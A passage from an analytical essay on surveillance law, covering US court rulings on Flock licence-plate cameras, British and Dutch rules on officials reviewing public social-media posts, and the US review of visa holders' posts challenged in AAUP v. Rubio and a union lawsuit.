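Most judges have ruled the other way. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, sued the city over its network of more than 170 Flock cameras. Records from the lawsuit showed that the cameras had logged one of them, Lee Schmidt, 526 times between 19 February and 2 July 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city. According to Smalley, he reasoned that the cameras record cars only at fixed places on public roads and do not follow drivers constantly, so they do not capture the whole of anyone's movements.

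Schmidt and his fellow plaintiff appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which was still considering the case in October 2026. The court will have to reconcile the result with its Baltimore ruling, in which it excused large gaps in the tracking, and with *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court had just overturned its decision.

A day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, in which two non-profits, one for immigrants and one for Muslims, had argued that warrantless searches of the city's plate records violate the state constitution. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, by their lawyers Nishar and Crocker (2026), calls the system inescapable, with nearly 500 cameras that photograph every passing car. The lawyers intend to appeal. At this stage of a case, a judge takes the plaintiffs' facts as true and asks only whether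 the law gives them a case, so the judge must have thought that even nearly 500 cameras were not enough to give them one.

The most direct answer to Hill came from Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama in the last week of November 2026. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex cited Hill in asking Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate-reader search and everything police had found because of it. Lewis was not persuaded. He quoted *Knotts* on public roads and described each record as "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time". He reasoned that the cameras collected data only when drivers passed them, and little even then. Hill had compared the growing network to a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis replied that a judge must rule on the facts as they are and may not speculate about what Flock might one day be able to do.

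Lewis has a fair point about drones. But in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court told judges to take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development, so they can look beyond the results of a single search. A month of snapshots is also very different from a single snapshot.

Flock Safety makes the same argument as Lewis. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* contrasts its pictures with the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter* and stresses what Roberts wrote about cameras. The company told reporters that Hill had ruled against "the overwhelming weight of authority" and that it expects a higher court to overturn her. It is right about the weight of authority, but some judges on its side have been less confident. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge refused to exclude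 plate-reader evidence but called the question "close and difficult". He found only that the system before him was not yet comparable to phone records.

### What the judges are counting

The facts in these cases line up badly with the results.

| Case | Period covered | How often the system recorded a position | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones* (2012) | 28 days | almost continuously | Yes, because police attached a device |
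| *Carpenter* (2018) | 127 days | about 101 times a day | Yes |
| Baltimore flights (2021) | up to 45 days | every second in daylight | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | 2 hours | every two minutes | Yes |
| *Kyle* (2026) | a month | fewer than 2 times a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) | about 4½ months | about 4 times a day | No |

Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt more than twice as often as the national network recorded Kyle, and he lost his case. Two hours of Google's location records would contain up to 60 positions, about as many as Kyle's month of sightings. Her sightings show less about any one afternoon but far more about where she travels.

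Judges who ask about the number of cameras are assessing how close the system comes to constant tracking. The judges in Norfolk, Alabama and Ohio all took this approach, which leads them to answer "not yet", but that answer has to change at some point if cities keep buying cameras. It is also unclear which cameras they should count, since Norfolk had fewer than 200 while the Texas sheriff could search 83,000.

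The case law on duration is equally awkward. Duration was nearly everything for Alito in *Jones*, the Court settled on seven days in *Carpenter*, and the majority in *Chatrie* found two hours enough. Hill cites *Chatrie* repeatedly but still stresses the "extended period", perhaps because, if duration never mattered, police could need a warrant even to check whether one car crossed one bridge on Tuesday.

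The judges disagree most over whether searching the database is a separate act from taking the photographs. Lewis found nothing private in each photograph and concluded that there was nothing private in the collection either. The Fourth Circuit, in the Baltimore case, and Hill, in Oklahoma, thought that an officer does something new by calling up one person's stored record. Under Lewis's approach, searching the records of visible cameras would probably never become unconstitutional, however good the software gets, unless the cameras come close to filming everything. Under Hill's approach, a driver can have rights against the database search even though she had none against being photographed.

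I don't expect the disagreement to last at this level, because the question is already before the appeals courts. Lawyers for a man convicted of armed robbery in Texas have asked the Fifth Circuit to throw out his conviction because police searched Flock without a warrant (Runnels 2026, *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*). The Eleventh Circuit has an earlier case from Lewis's court, in which the State of Georgia (2026) and 15 other states have filed a brief supporting the government. The federal appeals court in Chicago was also due to hear a challenge to Illinois's cameras (Bilyk 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*).

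### Kerr's objection

Kerr thinks judges have only two coherent options. They can treat every query of the plate records as a Fourth Amendment search, or they can treat none that way as long as the cars are on public roads. Most people will want a rule in between, but he argues that nobody can make such a rule workable.

If a court made the number of cameras decisive, a town would stay just below that number. If the court objected instead to combining data from different cameras, it would have to say at which point a combination becomes a search. Officers have always combined information, and it used to count as good police work, but now, Kerr says, "we think of that as potentially constitutionally problematic". He raised similar questions in a 2012 article on the mosaic theory, including how long tracking must last to count as a search and whether several methods of surveillance count together.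 He expects judges to drift towards the two extremes.

When Alaniz entered the plate, he could not have known whether he would get two sightings in Tulsa or fifty across the country. If the results determine whether the query was a search, the same kind of query is lawful for one car and unlawful for another, and an officer cannot tell which until after running it.

Kerr objects to rules that depend on adding up individual acts of surveillance, not to adapting the law to new technology. On Lawfare's podcast he described a pattern in the Supreme Court's cases on cars, telephones and GPS, in which the Justices adjust the rules as technology changes, "trying to maintain the role of the Fourth Amendment". He calls this equilibrium adjustment.

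Judges could avoid part of the problem by counting the days of records an officer requests rather than the days the search returns. *Carpenter* did this when it based its seven-day holding on a request to a phone company that produced only two days of records. A rule that police need a warrant to request more than a few days of a car's history would be easy to follow, because the officer chooses the dates before searching. Any particular number would be arbitrary, but the Supreme Court has accepted arbitrary limits elsewhere. It generally gives police 48 hours to bring someone they have arrested without a warrant before a judge, and it makes them wait 14 days before again questioning certain suspects who have asked for a lawyer.

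Another reply is that judges have managed better than Kerr feared. The law professor Matthew Tokson studied more than 800 rulings that cited *Carpenter* in its first three years. He found that judges mostly relied on a few factors, above all how revealing the data was, how much of it police obtained and whether the person had disclosed it automatically. Those factors still leave room for Hill and Lewis to disagree about the same company's cameras, so the study is stronger evidence that judges share a method than that they reach the same answers.

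Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which represents the Norfolk plaintiffs, argues that *Chatrie* has removed the need for a middle ground. He told Smalley that the factors from that case fit plate readers "to a T". He is choosing one of Kerr's two coherent options, and Kerr could accept it as workable, but it would require warrants for a great many routine searches.

I find the objection strong against any test that counts cameras or sightings, but fairly weak against one that counts the days an officer asks for. The date range is on the form, so nobody has to calculate a mosaic to apply that test.

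### Crimes solved, and contracts cancelled

Police value the cameras because most serious crimes in America involve a car, and a witness may remember the car's colour when nobody saw the driver's face. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, a tip about a grey car and searches of Flock's cameras helped Rhode Island police find the car and identify the man who had rented it.

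It is harder to say how often the cameras help to solve crimes. Flock has claimed that its technology helps to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States, citing a study by its own employees. One of the academics who oversaw the study later told journalists that police records were too patchy to support the analysis. Independent research suggests that the cameras help, but does not support so large a figure. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) notes that defenders of the cameras can cite studies suggesting that they reduce car theft and help to solve other crimes.

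He also reports numerous cases of officers using plate readers to stalk women. People have protested against the cameras and vandalised them, and more than 80 cities have cancelled their contracts or declined to renew them. Stanford University, which had 19 Flock cameras, switched to a supplier with a narrower service after a debate on campus.

This is good evidence for the traditional view of overt surveillance. Residents could see the cameras and got rid of them through politics, without waiting for the Supreme Court. Phone location records never met similar opposition, because people can't see them being collected. But the complaints that led to the cameras' removal were largely about searches of the data, which the public learned of from query logs, court cases and reporters. If a city's officers entered only "investigation" as the reason for each search, residents would find very little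 in the logs to complain about.

A warrant requirement would have stopped Alaniz, who had no evidence to show a judge. Officers with good evidence against the owner of a known car could usually get a warrant, with some delay. The hardest cases would be the ones police care about most, where they have a crime and a description but no plate. They would then need permission to search through data on everybody's cars to find the right one, as they searched through data on everybody's phones in *Chatrie*, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided whether any warrant can authorise that.

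## Police and military research on public web pages in Britain and the Netherlands

People who post on a public web page have chosen to let strangers read it, unlike drivers, who cannot avoid being recorded by licence-plate cameras. But neither Britain nor the Netherlands lets officials read public posts quite as freely as anyone else can. British officials should consider getting authorisation if their reading is covert and likely to reveal private information. In the Netherlands, the rules depend instead on how much of a person's life the reading will show, whether or not the person knows about it.

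### When a British official needs permission to read

Parliament passed RIPA before Facebook or Twitter existed. The Home Office's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* later explained how directed surveillance, the category for planned covert watching, applies to the internet.

A police officer who searches for a name, address or telephone number to find out whether somebody has an online presence is unlikely to need authorisation. The same is true of a customs officer who looks over a profile to see whether its owner is relevant to an investigation. The Home Office calls such checks "simple reconnaissance". People have little expectation of privacy in a telephone directory or the register of companies, and less than usual in posts meant for a wide audience.

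Officers may need authorisation once they decide to monitor a profile or record information from it. The Home Office lists factors for them to weigh, including whether the research is about a particular person or group, whether officers will keep the results or combine them with other intelligence, whether they will view the same person's pages repeatedly, and whether they will pick up details about friends and family. No single factor is decisive, and the Home Office sets no number of visits after which officers must apply.

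If the customs officer already intends to record the person's habits, intentions or associations when first opening the profile, the Home Office thinks an authorisation may be advisable "even for that single visit".

Search terms can also show the purpose of a search. Officers who search social media for the name of an event they are policing would not normally need authorisation, but they may need it if they search for the name of a group, even if they don't know who its members are. Researchers can likewise run automated tools that look for slang used in illegal trade, but should reconsider whether they need authorisation once they enter somebody's name. During a public order incident, officers may monitor accounts without authorisation as an immediate response to events.

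### Why reading a web page can be covert

An officer who reads a web page at a desk is not hiding, so it is not obvious that the reading meets RIPA's test for covert surveillance. The Home Office says that using the internet may itself count as a way of keeping the person unaware, even if the officer takes no further steps to conceal anything. It adds that people who post openly, even those who never changed their privacy settings, did not do so for the benefit of covert investigators.

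The Home Office's advice on reading public web pages is stricter than the guidance on overt street cameras. Police can search camera recordings after a crime without authorisation, but they may need it to go through a campaigner's old posts, and the advice applies regardless of when she wrote them. One reason may be that people can see from a sign that an authority is recording them, while nothing on a social media site shows users that police are reading their posts.

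Telling people about the monitoring can remove the need for authorisation. The Home Office says the activity may be overt, and authorisation will not normally be available, if an authority has taken reasonable steps to inform the public or particular individuals that surveillance is or may be taking place. A council might argue that a notice on its website, warning residents that staff may look at their public posts, is enough. A notice that hardly anybody reads should not be enough, given what the Home Office expects of police who fly a drone over a demonstration, but the Home Office does not define reasonable steps for online monitoring.

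Even with a valid notice, the council would have to comply with data protection law and Article 8, and in *Catt* the police breached Article 8 by keeping records they had gathered overtly. But no authorising officer would have to decide beforehand whether the research was necessary and proportionate, and residents would have to rely on challenging it afterwards.

An officer who goes beyond reading and talks to the campaigner under a false identity may need the separate kind of authorisation that covers informants and undercover officers.

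Much of this depends on officers' own judgement. Inspectors can read a force's applications, but an officer who decides that a search was only reconnaissance does not make one. Unless the force also logs those searches, inspectors cannot check whether officers are classifying them correctly. Dutch inspectors found this problem when they examined the country's intelligence services.

### The Dutch test

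Under a 2017 act, the two Dutch intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, can use publicly accessible sources under a general power, but they need authorisation, on a written and reasoned request, to collect data about a person systematically (*stelselmatig*). *Automated OSINT* (2022), a review by CTIVD, the committee that oversees both services, defines collection as systematic if the service can reasonably foresee that it will obtain a "more or less complete view of certain aspects of an individual's private life". Dutch legislators made this distinction after a 2016 privacy assessment showed that systematic research into individuals could intrude much further than an occasional look.

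The service has to apply the test before the search, based on what it can foresee, so a surprising result does not make the search unlawful afterwards. The picture need only be "more or less" complete and cover certain aspects of a person's life. A thorough account of somebody's political activity would therefore be enough, even if it contained nothing about their health or family.

This test does not depend on whether the research is secret. The AIVD would need authorisation to go through ten years of a campaigner's posts even if it told her beforehand, but the test would not require authorisation for secretly looking up only her telephone number.

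### A new power for the Dutch police

The Dutch police are about to get a similar rule. Parliament finished adopting a new Code of Criminal Procedure in February 2026. Article 2.8.8 provides a specific legal basis for systematically copying personal data from publicly accessible sources, which criminal procedure law had not separately regulated. If police suspect that someone has committed a crime, a public prosecutor can order an officer to do this copying, by hand or automatically. An order lasts up to three months, and the prosecutor can renew it for up to three months at a time.

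When there is a suspect, the prosecutor can order systematic copying of public posts without asking a judge. Police who want to hack into a suspect's phone need an investigating judge's permission and a suspected offence that carries at least four years in prison. Legislators evidently regard copying public posts as much less intrusive. The prosecutor does need a judge's permission to order systematic copying in inquiries without a suspect, where there are only signs that people within some group are planning or committing serious crimes.

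The new power is in the code's chapter on covert powers, probably because police will nearly always use it without telling the suspect. Its wording does not require the copying to be secret.

The Dutch justice ministry's draft decree on covert powers, the *Besluit heimelijke bevoegdheden*, proposes rules for automated copying. Police software would have to keep continuous logs of what officers did, who had access and which data they copied. Officers would have to be able to limit the software, as far as possible, to the sources the prosecutor named. Each copy would have to match the original exactly and carry the date, time and web address where the software found it. Only designated officials could open the logs or the stored data.

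These rules would make it fairly easy for a defence lawyer or a judge to check what the police took. They do much less to regulate how the police use it afterwards. The ministry defines the software as an application that detects and copies personal data, and the ministry's chapter on copying has no rule about which queries officers may run on the collected data or what they may infer from it. The government is reforming the wider rules on processing criminal data separately and in stages. The new power therefore takes account of analysis mainly through the word "systematic".

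The whole code is due to take effect on 1 April 2029. In March 2026 the justice ministry sent parliament a first set of amendments, the *Wijziging van het nieuwe Wetboek van Strafvordering* (2026). In May government IT advisers warned that, on the current approach, the necessary computer systems would not be ready in time.

### The army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

Both countries' tests apply only to officials who have some power to investigate people. The Dutch army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), set up on 20 March 2020, soon after the coronavirus reached the country, had no such power.

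The centre's job was to map the spread of disinformation about the virus and the crisis around it. NL Times' *Defense secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020) recounts how the newspaper NRC revealed in November 2020 that, as part of this work, soldiers had spent months observing social movements, including the Yellow Vests and Viruswaarheid, a group opposed to the coronavirus measures. They also monitored an alternative media site and tracked where people could pick up the paper edition of an alternative newspaper. The army shared reports containing its interpretations with at least the police and the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism.

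Two members of the lower house, Belhaj and Karabulut, asked that month who had approved the centre and on what legal basis. The government took until May 2021 to finish answering (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Belhaj (D66) en Karabulut (SP)*, 2021). By then the defence ministry's internal privacy supervisor had analysed 80 of the centre's reports (Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming Defensie, 2021).

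The supervisor concluded that the centre had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. It found that the army should never have collected, processed and analysed data about citizens without a separate legal basis or mandate, and could have done so only if the civil authorities had asked for its assistance. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, accepted the criticism. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, Belhaj accused the ministry of using an experiment as a pretext for a military operation on Dutch soil. In 2023 a commission of inquiry, the Onderzoekscommissie Brouwer, returned to the affair in *Grondslag gezocht* (roughly "legal basis wanted").

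The centre would have been just as unlawful if the army had announced it publicly, because an announcement does not give an army unit a legal basis for processing citizens' data. The secrecy made the affair a scandal, and the reports might have kept circulating if NRC had not found out.

British surveillance rules would have divided the centre's work differently. The Home Office accepts that officials may monitor the internet for themes and trends without authorisation if this is not part of a specific investigation, so mapping how a rumour spreads would probably not have needed authorisation. Following the Yellow Vests by name for months looks much more like the "group x" search for which officers may need it. A public body can get authorisation only on grounds listed in the Act and for its own specific functions, so an army unit that wanted to watch domestic protest groups might well not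 have qualified.

In *Information manoeuvre and the Netherlands armed forces*, Ducheine and Pijpers argue that parliament should close the gap in the law, because it is hypocritical to demand security from the armed forces and then withhold the tools they need to be ready. This is a reasonable case for giving soldiers a clear and limited power to train with real information, but it also implies that they had no such power in 2020. It is harder to see why soldiers preparing for deployment would need to know where Dutch people picked up a particular newspaper.

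### How two intelligence services applied the test

CTIVD investigated a different problem, in which officials had a legal power but had not thought enough about what their new tools could do. It studied the AIVD's and MIVD's use of automated open-source intelligence tools between mid-2020 and March 2021, and published its report in Dutch in February 2022.

An analyst with such a tool can search hundreds of sources at once for a name or phone number. The software displays the results together and can draw a network of the person's contacts. Some of the sources are ordinary news sites and social media, while others contain personal data that hackers have leaked or location data that companies gather through advertisements in phone apps. A vendor may combine several of these datasets into one with billions of data points and may be reluctant to explain where the data came from.

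CTIVD pointed out that legislators had not taken any of this into account when they wrote the 2017 act. They had in mind news articles and the public parts of social media, and they classed open-source research as a power that was not very intrusive. The committee recommended a more foreseeable legal basis, with safeguards for the tools and the data behind them.

The MIVD, the military service, carried out systematic research with an automated tool 73 times in the period, and the AIVD did so once. Automated tools were already part of the MIVD's normal work while the AIVD was still testing them, and each use could cover several people, so the higher count does not mean that the MIVD was less careful.

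But both services had misread the word "systematic". Under AIVD policy, a single search for a target's name in an automated tool was never systematic. CTIVD objected that even a simple check with such a tool could return so much information, of so many kinds, that copying the results would give a more or less complete view of part of someone's life. The MIVD had otherwise paid more attention to the criterion, but it had exempted "business information" about fighters, meaning their methods, activities and networks. CTIVD found no legal ground for the exemption, and the MIVD dropped it during the investigation.

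The committee also could not check where the services drew the line in practice between ordinary and systematic searches, because the services did not always record a search under the general power if it found nothing. Before using a tool, both services had looked closely at the risk of exposing their staff, their operations or the people they were investigating, but they had not made a similar assessment of the tool's effect on those people's privacy.

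CTIVD found one working safeguard. Neither service took measures against anyone based on a query alone, because staff first had to write up the results, often together with other information. Staff who doubted a result also checked it against another tool or source. But the committee concluded that the services did not understand their tools well enough to comply with the law.

This seems to have taken some time to correct. Computable reported that, in a later evaluation, CTIVD recommended that the services state by the end of the year which open-source tools they use and take steps against unlawful use of the underlying sources.

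### One campaigner under both tests

Suppose a woman has campaigned against a local arms factory for ten years and posted about it in public. An official asks an AI agent about her. It reads all her posts once and, a minute later, produces a profile of the marches she attended, the people she went with, how her views changed and when she seemed discouraged. The official saves the profile to a file, though nobody has followed her or returned to her page.

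The table compares this with some variations. The Dutch column applies the test as it stands for the intelligence services.

| What the official does | Authorisation under the British code | Authorisation under the Dutch test |
|---|---|---|
| Searches her name to see whether she has an account | Unlikely to be necessary | No, unless the tool will foreseeably return much more |
| Has the agent read her posts once and files the ten-year profile | Advisable, even for one visit | Yes |
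| Does the same after telling her about it | Not normally available, because the surveillance is overt | Yes |
| Checks her page every week and records only the dates of meetings | Worth considering, because of the repeated viewing and the record | Depends how much the dates show about her |
| Has the agent summarise everyone's posts about a march, without names | Not normally necessary | Probably not |

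Both tests handle the basic case better than one might expect, because neither requires the official to spend much time on the person being researched. The Home Office's customs officer example covers a profile built in a single visit, and CTIVD rejected the idea that one query is always harmless.

The British test's main weakness is its treatment of notice. If officials warn the campaigner, the authorisation procedure no longer applies, though the profile reveals just as much about her. The Home Office's advice also depends heavily on what the official meant to do. "Reconnaissance" is a useful idea when a person opens a page, checks whether it is relevant and stops. But an AI agent asked whether the campaigner is of interest may read the full ten years and return the profile as its explanation, giving the results of an investigation to an official who meant only to take a first look.

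The room the Home Office leaves for general monitoring is another weakness. Officials who search for a name should consider authorisation, but an agent could start from a theme, such as opposition to the factory, and finish with a list of the most active opponents. The Home Office says officials should consider authorisation once they decide to monitor the people they discover. A human researcher makes that decision before writing a profile, but an agent can write profiles while it is still looking for themes, so the decision may come too late to protect the people profiled.

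The Dutch test avoids the problem of notice but is hard to apply before a search. An official who enters a name does not know whether the person has posted three times or three thousand times, much as the deputy in Oklahoma could not know how many sightings a plate would return. If officials must assume there are many posts, almost every search with a capable agent is systematic, and they will need authorisation to find out whether somebody has an account. If they may assume there are few, the effect is the same as the AIVD's old policy.

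CTIVD's solution is to assess the tool before anyone uses it, which seems right but incomplete. A service can know what an agent usually returns, even if it cannot know what the agent will return about a particular campaigner. It could also set the agent to report only whether an account exists, unless the official has an authorisation for more. Officials would then follow a limit on what they request instead of having to predict the results, which would be much easier to obey and to check.

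But the agent may still have to read all the posts to give the short answer. The Dutch definition depends on the view of a person's life that officials obtain by copying data. It is unclear whether they have obtained such a view if the software has processed ten years of posts but shown them only one word. The draft police rules would require exact copies of what the software collects. They do not address summaries, which are not exact copies and may contain conclusions the campaigner never posted, some of them wrong.

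The Dutch police would also face a restriction regardless of how complete the profile is. Outside organised crime, terrorism and exploratory inquiries, a prosecutor can order systematic copying only when police suspect a crime, so police could not use it on a peaceful campaigner suspected of nothing. British officials must show that directed surveillance is necessary on one of the Act's grounds, but its subject does not have to be a suspect.

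The Dutch test handles large-scale research poorly because it applies to one person at a time. An official could have an AI agent write two lines on each of the campaigner's 5,000 followers, recording only who they are and whether they oppose the factory. No single entry would give a more or less complete view of anyone's life, although the list would be a register of political opinions. The Home Office's factors suit this case better because they include research aimed at a group and the recording of third parties, but an authorising officer in the organisation that wanted the list would still make the decision.

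## US review of foreign students' and visa holders' public posts

The US government announced that it was reviewing public posts, whereas the Dutch army kept its own research on them quiet until a newspaper exposed it. From early 2025, officials told foreign students and other visa holders that the government was reading their posts and would cancel the visas of those whose views it considered hostile. Federal agents arrested several of the people whose posts they had reviewed and held them for deportation. On the usual reasoning, this would still count as a mild form of surveillance, because both the posts and the warning were public.

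### Who comes under review

In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the federal judge William Young (2025) traces the effort to two executive orders. President Trump signed the first on 20 January 2025, to ensure that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" towards its citizens, culture or government. The second, signed nine days later, concerned antisemitism, especially on campuses, where students had protested over the war in Gaza. On 28 February Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, sent consulates a cable headed "Catch and Revoke". He instructed consular officers to monitor visa holders inside and outside the country, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it.

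Officials have since widened the review well beyond students. The table draws mainly on the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) filed in court by the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions, which quotes many of the cables and announcements.

| Date | Whom officials said they would review, or began reviewing |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 5,000 people named on lists of campus protesters |
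| March 2025 | Some applicants for student and exchange visas, including those who had held one in the US during the 2023–24 protests |
| June 2025 | All applicants for student and exchange visas |
| August 2025 | All holders of US visas, at least 55 million people, under "continuous vetting" |
| December 2025 | Applicants for skilled-worker (H-1B) visas and their dependants |
| February 2026 | About 3.5 million people a year involved in applications such as those for green cards, who must list their accounts from the past five years |

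The State Department said it checks all visa holders for signs such as support for terrorism. The unions believe this includes reading their posts, but have not yet had to prove it. Officials have counted far fewer social media checks than there are visa holders. The agency that decides green-card applications completed 12,502 in the 2025 fiscal year.

Officials also rely on information that people did not choose to publish. Since June 2025 the State Department has told student visa applicants to set all their accounts to "public". In a May 2025 cable about visitors to Harvard, Rubio had suggested that a private account might be "reflective of evasiveness". Since 2019 visa applicants have also had to register the account names they use on 20 platforms, including pseudonyms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute, Brennan Center React to Court Ruling*, so the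 government has less need for software that identifies who is behind an account. Unlike the driver in *Knotts*, a student who makes her account public because a consulate told her to has disclosed little voluntarily.

### From a list of names to an arrest

Much of what is known about the early reviews comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a suit by the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association. Judge Young held a nine-day trial in July 2025.

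Peter Hatch, who runs an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security, testified that his superiors told him in early March to look into campus protesters. They pointed him to Canary Mission, a website he had not heard of, which lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. A small group of analysts would have needed six months to review the names, which Hatch knew would be unacceptable, so he moved people from counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cyber work to form a "Tiger Team". Senior officials and another activist group, Betar, supplied more names.

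The team wrote a "report of analysis" on fewer than 5% of the people it looked up. Another Homeland Security division chose which reports to send to the State Department with a letter asking for action. John Armstrong, the department's senior consular official, could revoke a visa. Before the government could deport a green-card holder over lawful speech, Rubio had to determine personally that the person's presence compromised a compelling foreign policy interest.

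The file on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, shows how an allegation on an activist website could become a government assessment without anybody finding new evidence. Analysts noted that his father-in-law was a senior Hamas figure. They cited "open source reporting" that he spread Hamas propaganda, along with his own posts that appeared to be "Pro-Palestinian content". The letter to the State Department described him as actively supporting Hamas terrorism. Armstrong's office looked for independent confirmation and found none, but he recommended deportation anyway, deferring to Homeland Security's assessment. Agents arrested Khan Suri outside his home.

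### What officials have confirmed about AI and revocations

Rubio refused to explain how officials find people, "because obviously we're looking for more people". Much of the information about their use of AI therefore comes from the press and from purchasing records, which the UAW and its co-plaintiffs have collected. In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. NBC News reported in April that a Homeland Security task force was using analytical tools to go through the social media of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students.

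Purchasing records show that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security both pay for software that searches social media. In September 2025 the State Department agreed to a $2.8 million contract for Dataminr, which uses AI to monitor news and posts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, has bought Tangles, which can search pictures for faces, assess the sentiment of a person's posts and put accounts on a watch list. Homeland Security lists several such products in its public inventory of AI systems.

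None of this shows that software chose any particular person whose visa the government revoked. The unions allege that officials use "these or other similar" tools, and the trial evidence about the Tiger Team concerns analysts working through lists.

Analysts could not review every visa holder that way. Human experts took 18 minutes per person in the profiling experiment by Chen and colleagues. At that rate, Hatch's 1,000 or so analysts would need nearly eight years to review 55 million people. Software could do it for less than $165 million at the experiment's price of under $3 a person, though it would get several facts wrong about many of them. The government could afford continuous vetting by machine, whether or not it is currently doing so.

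It is also unclear how many people have lost visas over their posts. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* cites a reported figure of more than 300 student visas revoked in the first half of 2025. A State Department cable in May 2025 reported that all visa revocations had risen 150% compared with the same weeks of 2024. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, spoke in November 2025 of "tens of thousands" of revoked visas but did not say how many were related to speech. The clearest cases are six people whose visas the State Department revoked in October 2025 for comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The department published examples of the comments.

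### The ruling in AAUP v. Rubio

On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that foreigners lawfully in the United States have the same free speech rights as citizens. He found clear and convincing evidence that Rubio and Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had set out to chill those rights. AAUP quotes his finding that they meant to "target a few for speaking out" and publicly deport them to frighten others into silence.

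At a hearing in January 2026, Young called the secretaries' conduct a "breathtaking" conspiracy but declined to issue a broad injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* (2026). A week later, he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part of the ruling. Both sides have appealed, and the government filed another brief on 29 October 2026.

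Young's order is about deportation, so it appears to leave officials free to keep reading posts and writing reports about them. In August 2026 another federal judge, Noël Wise, held that policies of deporting foreign students over their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

### The unions' challenge to the monitoring itself

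The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department, Homeland Security and other agencies in New York on 16 October 2025. They asked the court to stop the government from monitoring posts for disfavoured opinions and to bar it from unlawfully using what it has already collected.

The government replied that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Standing requires a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can put right. The unions answered that the damage to their members' speech was such an injury. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go ahead on 1 October 2026, according to an announcement by EFF (2026), whose lawyers represent the unions. He has not yet decided whether the programme works as the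 unions say or whether it is unlawful.

### Why the plaintiffs rely on free speech

Neither suit rests on the Fourth Amendment. People can hardly claim a reasonable expectation of privacy in public posts. A lawyer could argue from *Carpenter* that ten years of posts together reveal much more than any one of them, but the phone records in that case were a by-product of carrying a phone, whereas people publish posts because they want others to see them.

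The First Amendment argument depends on why officials singled someone out. If they searched for a viewpoint and punished the person who held it, it doesn't matter that the post was public. The plaintiffs therefore have a strong case against the use of the analysis, and a plausible one against searches designed to find particular opinions.

It would do much less about software that profiled every visa holder regardless of opinion, or about a secret file that never led to any action. European human rights law can apply to such a file, as it did in *Rotaru*. American plaintiffs generally need to show that the government treated them badly because of what they said or deterred them from speaking.

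### People who deleted posts or kept quiet

The unions surveyed their members to show that the government's monitoring was affecting how they used social media. Over 1,000 UAW members responded, and 770 of them already knew about the monitoring. Of those 770, 471 (61%) said they had changed what they did on social media because of it. That included 217 (84%) of the 257 who said they were not citizens, and about half of the others, often because they feared for foreign friends or relatives.

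Altogether, 384 people held back from posting at least once, 178 removed posts and 122 deleted accounts. Some withdrew from union activities, but some citizens said the monitoring had made them more active.

These percentages probably overstate the effect among foreign academics generally. The union represents about 120,000 workers in higher education, and members who had deleted their posts were more likely to answer. The unions gathered the evidence for a lawsuit, and the questionnaire described the programme as "viewpoint-driven". It also left out people who had never heard of the monitoring and so could not have been frightened by it. Still, 217 foreigners said they had changed something, and a court does not need a national average to decide on standing.

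The testimony in *AAUP v. Rubio* covers fewer people in more detail. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University with a green card, cancelled trips abroad, stopped protesting and gave up work on an article about Hamas and Israel. She said she would resume such activities if the policy ended. Her fear began when agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University protester who also had a green card, so it is hard to say how much of her silence was due to the monitoring rather than the arrest. The same problem arose with the activists Murray and colleagues interviewed in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

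### The government's case

The government's first argument is that nobody has a right to a visa. Rubio said officials would refuse applicants who announced that they supported Hamas and meant to disrupt universities, so officials should also be able to remove people who do these things after arriving. Congress lets him revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion", with no exception for lawful opinions like the one that limits deportations on foreign policy grounds.

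The second argument for the review is security. Armstrong told the court that getting such decisions wrong could lead to another September 11. Hatch said his analysts looked for violence, incitement and obstruction as well as support for terrorist groups. It would be odd for a consular officer to ignore an applicant's public post praising a bombing when any employer could read it.

Both arguments are persuasive for applicants who have not yet entered the country and for threats of violence, but much weaker for Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. According to the UAW and its co-plaintiffs, a State Department official worried that there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. The department revoked her visa anyway, and agents detained her. An immigration judge later ended her deportation case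 because Homeland Security had not proved its grounds.

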